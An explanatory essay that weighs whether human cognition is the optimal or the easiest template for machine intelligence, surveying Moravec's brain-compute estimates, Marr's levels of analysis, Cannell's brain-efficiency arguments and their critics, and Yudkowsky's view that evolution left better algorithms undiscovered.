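# Is human cognition the best or the easiest model for building machine intelligence?

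## What the question asks

Human cognition is the way people perceive, learn, reason and plan. The brain is the only known system with all the abilities that builders of machine intelligence hope to reproduce, so people often use it as a benchmark when they estimate when machines will match human thought and what it will cost. They usually reason that because the brain performs X operations per second, a machine as capable as a person will need a computer that performs about as many.

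The roboticist Hans Moravec made a well-known estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*. He began with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points of an image, roughly ten times a second. A program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 100 trillion instructions per second. Forecasters have used figures of this kind to predict when machines will match human intelligence. Moravec projected in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010, according to Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). A later forecast by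 Ajeya Cotra centred on the 2050s, which no longer looks plausible according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*.

The multiplication assumes that programmers could write algorithms, the step-by-step methods that lead from an input to an output, for the rest of the brain that need the same amount of computation per unit of tissue as those for edge detection. Moravec's total works out at 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he conceded is probably too few to simulate a real one. His figure is the computation that "very efficient programs" need to reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve together. Programmers had such programs for edge detection but not for most of what the rest of the brain does.

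Even a perfect count of the brain's operations would not establish how few a machine needs to match it. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compares this to a town that wants a second bridge over the same river. If somebody counts 100,000 bricks in the old bridge, the town knows that 100,000 are enough, but not how few would do. Carlsmith therefore treats brain-based figures as amounts that would suffice given the right software, which "may be very hard to create".

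To say that a machine will need "about X" computation is to make two claims. The first, that it will need at least X, is true only if nobody finds an algorithm that does the same work with much less computation. The second, that it will need no more than X, is true only if somebody finds an algorithm at least as efficient as the brain's. Counting the brain's neurons and signals doesn't show whether either claim is true.

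### Optimal and easily implementable

Human cognition is *optimal* if no other design does better by some stated measure, such as computation or energy. It is *easily implementable* if turning it into working software would take little research and engineering, however much computation or energy the software then uses. Either claim can be true without the other, though people often make them together.

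The Fourier transform, which breaks a signal such as a sound recording into its component frequencies, is a simple case. A programmer can copy the textbook definition almost directly into a few lines of code, which perform about *n*² multiplications for a signal of *n* samples. The fast Fourier transform, which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, gives the same answer in only about *n* log₂ *n* steps by repeatedly splitting the samples into halves and reusing the partial results. For a million samples, the direct method takes a trillion steps and the fast one takes about 20 million, about 50,000 times fewer. The direct method is easier to implement but far from optimal, and the fast one depends on an idea that the definition does not suggest.

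How easy a design is also depends on how capable the machine must be. A forum discussion, *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2*, uses an analogy with transport: hitching a cart to a horse is easier than building an internal combustion engine, but building a modern car is easier than re-engineering a horse to be as fast and strong as one. Someone could therefore believe that imitating the brain is the shortest way to a machine that equals people, but a poor way to one that far surpasses them.

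The two claims about the brain can combine in four ways. If its methods are both the most efficient and the easiest to build, the first capable machines will need about X and later ones will not need much less. If they are the easiest to build but inefficient, the first machines may need about X and later ones only a fraction of that. If they are the most efficient but very hard to reproduce, developers will probably reach human-level performance with a less efficient method that needs more than X. If they are neither, we can conclude from X only that one design with that requirement exists.

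A program that needs less computing power can also be harder to devise. In an essay published by Edge, Moravec considered what happens when programmers imitate the brain by reproducing large functions whole instead of small ones piece by piece. They can replace more of the brain's machinery with something more efficient, which reduces the computing power required. But the number of possible programs also grows, and an efficient one becomes harder to find. Moravec thought the computers of his day might already be able to run a humanlike program, but that devising it might take lifetimes of work by geniuses. He thought it just as possible that even the most efficient program would need many times more power than a personal computer had.

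### What is being compared: task, algorithm or machinery

"Human cognition" is ambiguous, and a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr helps to separate its meanings. In his 1982 book *Vision*, he argued that understanding a device that processes information requires describing it at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

The most abstract level is the task, which covers what the device computes and why. A cash register adds. Addition is the right operation because buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not change the bill, and returning an item should cancel its price. The next level is the algorithm and the way it represents its inputs and outputs. The register might use Arabic numerals and add them from right to left, carrying when needed. Using Roman numerals would leave the task the same but make the procedure much more awkward.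 The last level is the physical machinery. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register's transistors, and two engineers once built a machine that plays unbeatable tic-tac-toe out of Tinkertoys, a children's construction set.

Humans can serve as a reference at any of these levels, but each level commits a developer to something very different. At the level of the task, humans supply only a list of things a machine should be able to do. Carlsmith defines such tasks purely as relations between inputs and outputs. One of his examples is reading a paper submitted to *Nature* and producing, within a week, a review as good as an average referee's. A developer can adopt that target without considering how referees think.

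The two claims in the question are mainly about algorithms. "Optimal" means that no other procedure for the same tasks uses fewer computational resources, and "easily implementable" means that programmers could get the human procedure running with less work than any other. Claims about energy and signalling speed concern the physical machinery. The brain's low power use, for example, may be due to its cells rather than its way of thinking.

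Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected, but the connections affect what "best" can mean. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) uses the Fourier transform as an example. Someone with fast digital memory will use the fast Fourier transform, while someone with a laser and photographic plates will use an optical method. Brains and chips differ in a similar way. Nerve fibres grow individually and in three dimensions, which makes wiring easy, and a brain has roughly 10,000 times as many connections as cells. In conventional computers, the number of connections is comparable to the number of logic gates. The best algorithm for neurons could therefore be a mediocre one for silicon, and a faithful copy of it might run inefficiently on a computer. It could still run, though. Marr dismissed the objection that computers cannot do the brain's work because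 brains operate in parallel, since any parallel program can be rewritten to run one step at a time.

The brain's algorithms are hard to observe, which makes them hard to copy. Marr warned against inferring them from recordings of nerve cells, and compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. He and Tomaso Poggio devised a procedure for matching the images from the two eyes to recover depth. Experiments on human perception later convinced them that the brain does not use it, and they devised another procedure for the same task that fitted the evidence better.

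Carlsmith makes a related distinction between three amounts that people confuse when they speak of computing power "equivalent" to the brain's: the amount needed to perform the brain's tasks by any means, the amount needed to perform them in a brain-like way, and the amount needed by a system that realistic training and engineering could find. Adding a requirement can raise the minimum but not lower it, since the system that needs the least computing power may be neither brain-like nor possible to find in practice.

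### Measures by which a design can be best

X measures only operations per second. Computer scientists usually state it in FLOP/s, where a FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. But a design also uses other resources, and calling it optimal means little until someone specifies which resource they mean.

| Measure | What it counts | Illustration |
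|---|---|---|
| Running compute | Operations that a finished system uses while it works | About 10¹⁰ FLOP for ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, to classify one picture (Carlsmith) |
| Training compute | Operations that go into making a system learn beforehand | About 10¹⁹ FLOP for the same network |
| Data | Examples or experience that the learner needs | 4.9 million games against itself for AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program |
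| Energy | Power drawn, or energy per task | About 300 watts for the V100, a graphics chip that performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s |
| Memory | Information that the system must store | 100 million megabytes for the brain, if each synapse holds one byte (Moravec) |
| Elapsed time | Delay between input and response | 21 milliseconds for a housefly to turn a visual signal into a change of torque in flight (Marr) |
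| Engineering effort | Research and programming before the system works | The person-years behind a new algorithm |

The last row is the one that "easily implementable" refers to.

Reducing one of these requirements can increase another. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, whose work Carlsmith cites, lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store every connection strength in a large brain simulation. His program instead regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step, which used less memory but more computation.

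Marr's housefly is an example of the same thing in an animal. Its visual system probably uses only a few triggers and measurements to steer it towards nearby moving specks, without building any picture of the world. Sometimes the fly wastes energy chasing a falling leaf, but it has energy to spare. A system that worked out the true size and distance of objects would avoid this mistake but need much more computation. The fly's vision is therefore excellent when judged by speed and computation, even though its accuracy is poor.

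### Some facts about brains and computers

A human brain contains a little under 100 billion neurons. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane passes a threshold, the cell fires a brief electrical pulse, or spike, which travels down a long fibre to the synapses, the junctions with other cells. There it can trigger the release of chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses. Each has a strength, or weight, that changes with experience, and neuroscientists believe these changes store most of what the brain remembers.

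The brain's parts are slow compared with a computer processor's. A spike lasts about a thousandth of a second, and many estimates put the average neuron at ten spikes a second or fewer, while a processor runs through billions of cycles a second. But the brain has an enormous number of parts working at once, on roughly 10 to 20 watts. Converting this activity into FLOP/s takes further assumptions, and published estimates differ by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

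An artificial neural network loosely follows this arrangement. Each of its units multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. These numbers, called parameters, play roughly the part that synaptic weights play in the brain. During training, a program runs the network on many examples and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to reduce the errors. The developer can then run the network on new inputs without changing the parameters. Large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, are trained this way to predict text.

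Training a model takes far more computation than using it once. On the figures in the table, ResNet-152 would have to classify a billion pictures to use as much computation as its training did. The brain-based figure X describes a brain at work, so it isn't enough on its own to estimate the computation needed for training.

People don't separate training from use this cleanly, because they keep learning while they think. Another difference, which Moravec observed, is that every animal has to learn for itself, while a company can train a program once and copy the result to any number of machines.

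Genes can specify only the brain's broad architecture and the rules by which it develops and learns, because the genome holds too little information to describe every connection. *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, in Neural Networks and Deep Learning, puts the human genome at about 3 billion base pairs, or 6 billion bits, and even a coarse description of the brain's connections at 70 quadrillion bits, more than ten million times as much. So someone who proposes human cognition as a model for machines might mean the adult brain with everything in it, or the much smaller set of principles that produced it.

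There are four competing views on whether engineers should model machine intelligence on human cognition. The first is that evolution has already brought the brain close to the best possible design, so machines will need about as much computation as the brain does. The second is that natural selection, which works without foresight, missed far better algorithms, so machines could think with much less computation. The third is that copying the brain is the easiest route, whether or not its design is optimal, because the brain is a working example and copying takes less insight than inventing. The fourth is that general learning methods, given enough computation, will produce capable machines without any model of human thought.

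## The view that the brain is close to the best possible design

Jacob Cannell, a programmer who specialises in graphics chips and neural networks, made a detailed case for this view in *Brain Efficiency* (2022). He compares the brain with the physical limits on computers by five measures: energy efficiency (operations per joule), space efficiency (operations per unit of area or volume), speed (the delay on tasks the brain has learned), circuit efficiency (how few components and steps the brain needs for basic operations such as filtering an image) and data efficiency (how little experience it needs to learn).

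Cannell lists a sixth measure, software efficiency, meaning how well a brain's learned algorithms suit important tasks. He says his article does not directly address it. He also limits his claim about circuits to tasks that mattered in evolution, such as vision. For newer tasks, such as multiplying large numbers, he thinks the case that the brain is inefficient is "quite strong".

How close the brain is to the best possible design affects how far machines could surpass it. If the brain uses a million times more energy than it needs to, chips could in principle become a million times more efficient than the brain. If it is already near the limit, chips that match its efficiency will have little room left to improve.

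There is good reason to expect the brain to use energy efficiently, since an animal must get every joule from food and, by Cannell's estimate, brain tissue has about ten times the power density of the rest of the body. The physicist David Wolpert thinks energy use this high justifies presuming that evolution has highly optimised the brain's use of energy, according to Open Philanthropy's interview notes, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020). *Principles of Neural Design* (2015), by the neuroscientists Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin, describes how brains keep their wiring short and send signals at the lowest rate that will do the job. A low rate saves energy because each spike carries more information when spikes are rare. The brain therefore likely wastes little compared with other arrangements of living cells. Cannell's claim is stronger, because he compares the brain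 with the limits for any ordinary computer.

### The energy argument, step by step

Cannell starts from a result that the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. Computers often discard information. For example, a computer that adds two numbers and keeps only the sum has no record of which two numbers it added. Physical processes do not destroy information, so erased information must pass into the surroundings as heat. Landauer's limit is the least heat that erasing one bit can release, *kT* ln 2, where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature this is about 0.02 electronvolts (eV), and one electronvolt is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules.

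Reliable computers need more than this minimum. A stored bit keeps its value because an energy barrier stops it from flipping, but random thermal motion sometimes pushes it over. For a barrier of energy *E*, the probability of an error is roughly *e*^(−*E*/*kT*). When *E* is only *kT* ln 2, this probability is one half, so the bit is as likely to be wrong as right. Cannell gives an error rate of about 1% at 0.1 eV and a negligible one at 1 eV. He therefore uses 0.1 eV as the energy of an unreliable operation and 1 eV, about 50 times Landauer's limit, as the energy of a reliable one.

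The forum user DaemonicSigil disputed this step in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but a computer does not have to lose all that energy when it erases the bit. A suitable device could recover everything except the original *kT* ln 2, much as an electric car recovers energy when it brakes. Cannell replied that ordinary chips and brains lose the full amount, and that he had meant only machines of that kind. When another commenter complained that "thermodynamic efficiency limits" suggests something much stronger, Cannell agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation".

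Cannell's factor of 50 therefore holds for today's computers, but physics does not require it. He doubts that anyone will soon build practical reversible computers, which avoid erasing information. Wolpert likewise told Open Philanthropy in an interview that most statistical physicists regard logically reversible computation as a non-starter.

#### Moving signals along wires

Brains and chips consist mostly of wiring, so Cannell next estimates the energy needed to send a bit along a wire. He divides the wire into segments about a nanometre long, roughly the space one electron needs, and treats each segment as a tiny computer that copies the bit to its neighbour. If each copy uses about 1 eV, a signal uses around 10⁻¹⁹ joules per nanometre, or 100 femtojoules per millimetre. He thinks lower voltages and elaborate error correction could reduce this to 10 femtojoules per millimetre, and real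 chips use similar amounts.

He then applies the figure to the brain. Its nerve fibres have a total length of about a billion metres and carry about ten bits per second on average, so reliable signalling would take about one watt. Estimates of the power the brain actually uses for signalling are within a factor of ten or so of this.

This step drew the most criticism. DaemonicSigil pointed out that moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. The physicist Steven Byrnes, in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), explained why chips still use so much. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would stand out from the noise in a wire. Engineers use the higher voltage for both because it is simpler. The energy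 lost in a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so this choice makes the losses about a million times larger than necessary. Byrnes described several remedies, such as tiny voltage converters or mechanical switches, but doubted that manufacturers would adopt them soon.

In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered money to anyone who examined Cannell's claims in depth. One of the winners, the user spxtr, tested the supposed limit on a commercial coaxial cable 100 metres long. If a transmitter feeds in one watt at 5 gigahertz, 94 milliwatts reach the other end and the cable loses 906 milliwatts as heat. Standard information theory gives that signal a capacity of about 160 billion bits per second. The loss is therefore about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, well under a hundredth of Cannell's lowest figure.

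Cannell told Byrnes that he regretted calling his limit "fundamental" and now described it as a trade-off, in which wires can use less energy if they are larger or slower. A coaxial cable, for example, is far too thick to connect transistors. He noted that the thinnest nerve fibres use about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre, while those with an insulating sheath use about 5 × 10⁻²¹, which is similar to the figure for copper wires. He took this match between biology and engineering as evidence that neither can do much better. But Byrnes's explanation of the voltage in chips accounts for the copper figure without such a limit, and he considered the match a coincidence.

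Gietelink Oldenziel, a self-described layman, had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), he said that he had become much more sceptical and that the model of wires as chains of tiny computers was "likely invalid", though he still thought many of the design trade-offs were sensible and important. Only the trade-offs still hold from this step of the argument. Thin, densely packed wires take a lot of energy to run with any current technology, but nobody has shown that the brain's wiring is within a factor of ten of a physical minimum.

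#### The work of a synapse

Finally, Cannell treats each synaptic event as the multiplication of an incoming signal by the synapse's strength. The brain does this multiplication in analog form, meaning that it represents a number by a physical quantity, here the quantity of charged particles that cross a membrane, rather than by ones and zeros.

Analog precision takes a lot of energy because the number of particles fluctuates randomly by about its square root. Distinguishing 256 levels, or eight bits, requires a fluctuation of at most about one part in 256, which takes around 256², or 65,000, particles. Cannell rounds this up to 100,000. At 0.1 eV each, one multiplication takes about 10,000 eV. He estimates that the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ of these per second, which would require between 0.1 and 1 watt. He adds that the number of ions that cross the membrane at a typical synapse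 is close to his prediction.

DaemonicSigil replied that computers don't have to multiply in analog form, and that a digital machine could in principle multiply two eight-bit numbers using less than 0.32 eV, the energy needed to erase the 16 input bits. Cannell called this unrealistic because it leaves out the many switches and wires inside a working multiplier. He thinks digital multipliers only begin to do better than analog ones at about eight bits.

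The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed precision of eight bits per synapse. Measurements of synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, suggest a precision of about five bits, and the same calculation then gives only about 1,000 particles. Cannell acknowledges that most synapses are less precise than eight bits. He argues that this doesn't reduce average energy use much, because the most precise synapses use most of the energy.

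Others think the same chemistry is wasteful. Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit, because neurons have to pump thousands of ions in and out to be ready for the next spike. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel also thought it very unlikely that the brain comes anywhere near Landauer's limit, and mentioned biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits.

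These judgements can be reconciled fairly easily because they depend on what a synapse is assumed to do. By Cannell's figures, a synaptic operation uses 10,000 eV, half a million times Landauer's limit for one bit. Nearly all that energy is wasted if the synapse only passes on a yes or a no, but much less is wasted if it has to store a number, multiply by it to eight-bit precision and adjust it with experience. Cannell defends the second description by comparison with artificial neural networks, which need roughly five to eight bits per parameter to learn well. One of his critics in the prize discussion still objected that the complexity of the task did not explain why a synapse needs ten thousand molecules to do it.

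Cannell's totals for wiring and synapses come to at most one or two watts, compared with ten for the whole brain, so he concludes that the brain is probably within about one order of magnitude of the energy limit for its size. That limit depends on size because a smaller brain would need shorter wires. He thinks the brain's radius is probably about ten times larger than necessary, and at most a hundred times. But a brain with a tenth of the radius and the same power would have to shed its heat through a hundredth of the surface. He calculates that it would reach about 1,180 kelvin if it lost heat only by radiation. That temperature is unrealistic because blood carries heat away from the brain, but cooling is still a constraint on an animal.

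### Why slow neurons can be a good bargain

The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, roughly a million times slower than the wires in a computer, and neurons are slower than processors by a similar factor. Cannell thinks this slowness makes sense for a machine with little energy to use.

Power use rises in proportion to the number of operations per second. A machine with as many synapses as the brain, each using as little energy per operation, would use about 10 watts at the brain's top rate of 1,000 cycles per second. It would use 10 kilowatts at a million cycles per second and 10 megawatts at a billion, the rate of an ordinary processor. A designer limited to 10 watts can therefore build either a large, slow memory or a small, fast one.

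Cannell argues that a learner gets more from a large memory because it needs to store its experiences. He estimates that a person takes in about 10¹⁵ bits in a lifetime. The brain's 200 trillion synapses, at five bits each, can store about the same amount, which he thinks is probably not a coincidence.

The brain also saves energy by storing information where it uses it. Each synapse holds its own strength and does its own multiplication, so only the neurons' outputs have to travel. A graphics chip keeps most of its numbers in separate memory and must fetch them. Cannell calculates that moving 10¹⁵ bits over three centimetres takes almost 3,000 joules, so a chip that did this 100 times a second would draw 300 kilowatts. The brain moves about 10,000 times fewer numbers over similar distances. Engineers can save energy on a chip by running many copies of a network together, so that each number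 the chip fetches serves all the copies.

The dispute about wires does not undermine this part of the argument, which depends only on a realistic estimate of the energy needed to move data. Cannell's estimate is close to what chips actually use. But the argument does assume a fixed and very small energy budget like an animal's, which a data centre does not have.

### Efficient hardware can run a wasteful algorithm

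A chip that operated at Landauer's limit could still waste most of its energy, for example by computing a Fourier transform directly instead of using the fast Fourier transform. Similarly, knowing how much energy a synapse uses per operation does not help determine how many operations thinking requires.

Cannell's evidence on circuits partly answers this. People can recognise a picture in a tenth of a second to a second. Since each stage of neurons takes about ten milliseconds, the brain has time for only a dozen to a hundred steps in a row, and Cannell doubts that any design could manage with many fewer. The retina and the first visual area of the cortex also filter images in a way that suits the statistics of natural scenes, and artificial networks trained on such images often learn similar filters. Cannell extends his conclusion from vision to the rest of the cortex because he regards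 it as a general learning system. Areas that normally handle vision can learn to process sound if their input comes from the ears.

But an algorithm that takes few sequential steps may still need a huge number of operations. One commenter on Cannell's article imagined a method of processing images that needs far fewer operations in total but has to do 1,000 of them one after another. Neurons would take ten seconds per image, which is too slow for an animal that has to avoid predators, so evolution could not have used this method. A processor that completes a billion steps per second would finish in a microsecond. Cannell argues that such methods are less efficient in practice than in theory, because a processor loses time and energy whenever it fetches data from a large memory. This weakens the commenter's objection for programs that constantly need new data, but much less for programs that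 can work with a small amount kept close to the processor.

He gives two further reasons to think that the brain's algorithms are good. First, natural selection shaped the brain's hardware and its learning methods over the same period, so if it did well with one, it probably did well with the other. Second, AI researchers tried many approaches and had the most success with neural networks. He regards their work as a second search that arrived at the same solution. In his debate with DaemonicSigil, he conceded that this argument is "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware.

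It is also much weaker. Researchers took the idea of neural networks from the brain, so the second search was not independent of the first. Even if it had been, two known methods performing about equally well is poor evidence that nobody will find a much better third. Yudkowsky thinks the mind's software is nowhere near the best possible.

### Birds, aircraft and the choice of measure

Cannell concludes that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine can be with 10 watts, limited cooling and one lifetime of experience. He therefore infers that economical machine intelligence will resemble the brain. He expects it to use neuromorphic chips, which imitate synapses by combining memory and processing, and to learn its skills through something like an education. He also expects it to need amounts of computation and data that are predictable and similar to the brain's.

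A commenter called Vaniver accepted much of the evidence but rejected this inference. He suggested that the brain, like a bird, may be efficient by a measure that matters little to engineers. Birds fly very far per calorie, but jet fuel is so cheap per calorie that an aircraft can waste a lot of it and still cost less to run, and a passenger flying from New York to London cares about speed rather than calories. Brains evolved when calories were scarce and cooling was difficult. Vaniver could run a 200-watt graphics chip at home for almost nothing and easily add a second, which nobody can do with a brain.

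In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that evolution typically produces complex, efficient designs even where a simple, inefficient one would serve human purposes almost as well or better. He concludes that the brain's efficiency is almost no evidence that a machine with similar abilities will be hard to build.

Cannell replied to Vaniver with an estimate that, once people knew the brain's remaining secrets, 1,000 graphics chips could run 1,000 brain-sized minds on about a megawatt, or one kilowatt each. Power and cooling would cost about $2,000 a year per mind, and renting the more expensive chips that companies use would bring the total to about $20,000. Kokotajlo replied that $2,000 a year was nothing for such a machine, and Cannell agreed that energy would probably not be a tight constraint on the first ones. By Cannell's figures, a machine could use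 100 times as much power as a brain and still be worth running.

The history of flight also gives some support to Cannell's side. *brains planes blimps and algorithms* recounts how the Wright brothers studied birds closely, developed simple models of lift and tested them in wind tunnels. Their aircraft had wings, but the wings had no feathers and did not flap. A machine might likewise use some of the brain's principles without needing the same amount of energy or computation, so resemblance to the brain would not be enough to justify using X as a forecast.

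Energy efficiency would matter more if people wanted very many of these machines. Cannell calculated in the prize discussion that if each one drew 20 kilowatts, the world's power supply of just under five terawatts would support only about 250 million of them. The same supply could run nearly 500 billion if each drew 10 watts, as the brain does. He also considers efficiency extremely important for robots.

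## The view that evolution left far better algorithms undiscovered

A brain can use energy efficiently and still run poor algorithms. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argued that human thinking is very far from the best possible design, and that the brain's algorithms are no closer to the best software than its neurons are to the physical limits of hardware. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon took a similar position in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), as did the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists the advantages a digital mind would have over a biological one. If they are right, the brain-based figure X is much too high an estimate of what machines will eventually need.

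### A search by small steps

Natural selection works on random mutations, and a mutation tends to spread only if its carriers leave more offspring. A mutation that gives its carriers a fraction *s* more offspring than average has only about a 2*s* chance of spreading through the whole species, because most new mutations die out by accident while they are still rare. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of *N*. In Yudkowsky's example, a mutation with a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000 has a 6% chance of spreading. Spreading would then take 875 generations, or about 20,000 years for people, whereas an engineer who found a 3% improvement could put it in the next model.

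Many improvements are also useful only once others have spread. If mutation B helps only animals that already have mutation A, selection cannot favour B until A is common, and a third mutation that depends on both takes longer still. Yudkowsky uses this to explain why human brains look so much like enlarged chimpanzee brains. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate the two species, too few to build a new organ however strongly selection favoured intelligence.

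Selection also cannot work towards a design whose early versions are of little use. Freely rotating wheels are very efficient, but evolution has produced them only a handful of times, because few of the intermediate steps are useful. Engineers can imagine the whole wheel and then build it. Evolution may have missed some methods of thinking for the same reason, although nobody can yet give an example as clear as the wheel.

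In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky concludes that the brain's software is not even 1% as efficient as it could be. He contrasts abstract reasoning with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the molecule cells use as fuel. The enzyme may be close to 100% efficient, which suggests that selection can reach a physical limit. But ATP synthase is more than 1.5 billion years old, and all metabolism depends on it. Abstract reasoning is far more complicated and far more recent, so selection has had little time to refine it. The comparison gives a good reason to expect some waste, but Yudkowsky does not calculate the 1%, and an enzyme's efficiency is a poor guide to an algorithm's.

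### Brains that evolved for other work

Evolution selected for reproduction, and for nearly all of human history nobody had more children because they were good at algebra or programming. Yudkowsky finds it remarkable that people can play chess with a visual system that evolved to spot tigers, or invent algorithms with a brain adapted mostly to outwitting other people. Bostrom compares vision with geometry. Seeing takes an enormous amount of computation but feels effortless, because the brain has specialised machinery for it. A geometry problem feels hard because people have to solve it with general-purpose thought. A digital mind could have specialised machinery for engineering or programming.

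Arithmetic is the clearest case. Most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, even though their brains perform trillions of operations every second. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) suggests how this could happen, using an analogy. A child has a $5,000 gaming computer, but her parents have locked it to run only Minecraft, a game in which players build things from blocks. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one in the game, but it manages only a few operations per second, however fast the computer is. Deliberate reasoning may similarly waste the brain's power by running on machinery that evolved for something else.

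Chess programs let us estimate how much computing power the brain wastes. The program Deep Rybka 3.0 plays far better than the former world champion Garry Kasparov while using 2.8 billion operations per second, and Moravec's figure for the whole brain is about 36,000 times higher. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, since Kasparov's brain was also running his body and interpreting what he saw. Yudkowsky also thinks that Kasparov used his brain surprisingly well, because he examined only about two moves a second yet could compete with IBM's Deep Blue, which examined vastly more. Kasparov must have applied a large part of his brain's power to chess, which nobody manages to do with multiplication.

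The more important question is how much of the brain's power a scientist can apply to science. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who said in 2018 that a brain much smaller than an insect's would be enough to play chess much better than any human. Byrnes found this plausible, because a network with fewer than 50 million parameters can probably do it and a honey bee has about a billion synapses. Christiano thought that science clearly makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better. He thought a mind only as smart as a crow, but designed for science, could conceivably do science much better than people.

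Chess and multiplication may be misleading guides to whether evolution left far better algorithms undiscovered. Programmers can state the rules of both exactly, and programs for these tasks save computation by leaving out everything the task does not require. Scientists use language, memory, spatial imagination and a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a program that replaced them could probably leave out much less.

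### Slow neurons and long calculations

Neurons are so slow that a brain can carry out only about 100 steps in a row during a quick task such as recognising a picture, a limit neuroscientists call the "100-step rule". Evolution therefore could not have used an algorithm with a million steps that each depend on the one before, even if a mutation had produced it.

Computers don't have this difficulty. Yudkowsky calculates that if people had kept one conversation going for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, it would now contain about 10¹² remarks. An ordinary processor performs about 100 times as many steps in a day.

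This matters because a sequential machine can do a parallel machine's work, but the reverse is not generally true. One processor can perform, one after another, the 1,000 operations that 1,000 slow processors perform at the same time, but the slow processors cannot speed up a calculation in which each step depends on the one before. Muehlhauser and Salamon add that for many known problems, the best parallel algorithm uses far more total computation than the best sequential one.

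Byrnes illustrated the drawback of haste with the sine, a function from trigonometry that repeats every 2π. If a program has only two ticks of a processor's clock to produce the sine of a number *x*, it has no time to calculate anything and must look the answer up in an enormous table. With ten ticks, it can first subtract the whole multiples of 2π from *x* and then use a much smaller table. With 200 ticks, it can calculate the sine without a table.

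A table of sine values can take much more memory than a formula. With an entry for every thousandth of a unit, the table needs about 6,300 entries to cover one period of the sine and 6.3 million to cover a thousand periods. A program that calculates the sine from a formula only has to store a few constants.

The sine example is about saving memory, and the slower method performs more arithmetic. But a brain's synapses both store information and calculate, so a brain that relied on huge tables to save time would need more synapses, and counting them to estimate its computing power would give a higher figure. An engineer with faster parts might not need the equivalent of most of those synapses.

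Byrnes thinks the brain contains at least one large workaround of this kind, the cerebellum. This structure at the back of the brain has about half of the brain's neurons, and he thinks it exists mainly to limit the harm done by slow signals. If he is right, a machine with fast wires could do without it. The saving would still be less than a factor of two, because the cerebellum has a smaller share of the brain's synapses than of its neurons.

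Yudkowsky regards it as obvious that faster sequential steps would let a mind run on fewer operations. But his argument shows only that the best design for a fast sequential machine needs no more operations than the best design for a slow parallel one. How many fewer it needs depends on whether the hard parts of thinking involve long chains of dependent steps, which nobody knows. Byrnes suspects that reasoning and planning might benefit more than vision would, and suggests that a machine could combine a large parallel processor with a small, fast sequential one. Cannell's objection about fetching data also applies here. Engineers have moved towards parallel hardware. Processors have gained little sequential speed since about 2004, and today's neural networks run on graphics chips that perform thousands of operations at once.

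### Human-level thought on a 286

Yudkowsky's most extreme estimate comes from a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which Byrnes quotes. Ngo asked how much people could improve AI on existing hardware if they worked only on the algorithms. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence could probably run "human-equivalent human-speed general intelligence on a 286", a chip that Intel introduced in 1982, though perhaps with less fine motor control. He would not be surprised if people eventually learned to run such an intelligence on a home computer from 1995, but he did not know whether getting close to that would take a hundred years or a thousand.

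A 286 performed roughly two million instructions per second, about one 50-millionth of Moravec's figure for the brain. A home computer from 1995 performed something like 100 million, about a millionth of his figure. Byrnes knew of no written justification for either claim.

He reports an objection based on vision. To process video in real time, a program needs at least a few operations for every pixel of every frame, which is already too much for a 286. Moravec's figures for the retina lead to the same conclusion. Examining a million points ten times a second takes ten million examinations a second, several times the number of instructions the chip can execute in that time. Yudkowsky could answer that people blind from birth think well, or that a mind could manage with much cruder vision, as the housefly does. So although the objection counts against a machine that sees as people do, it doesn't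 clearly show that a 286 couldn't support human-like thought.

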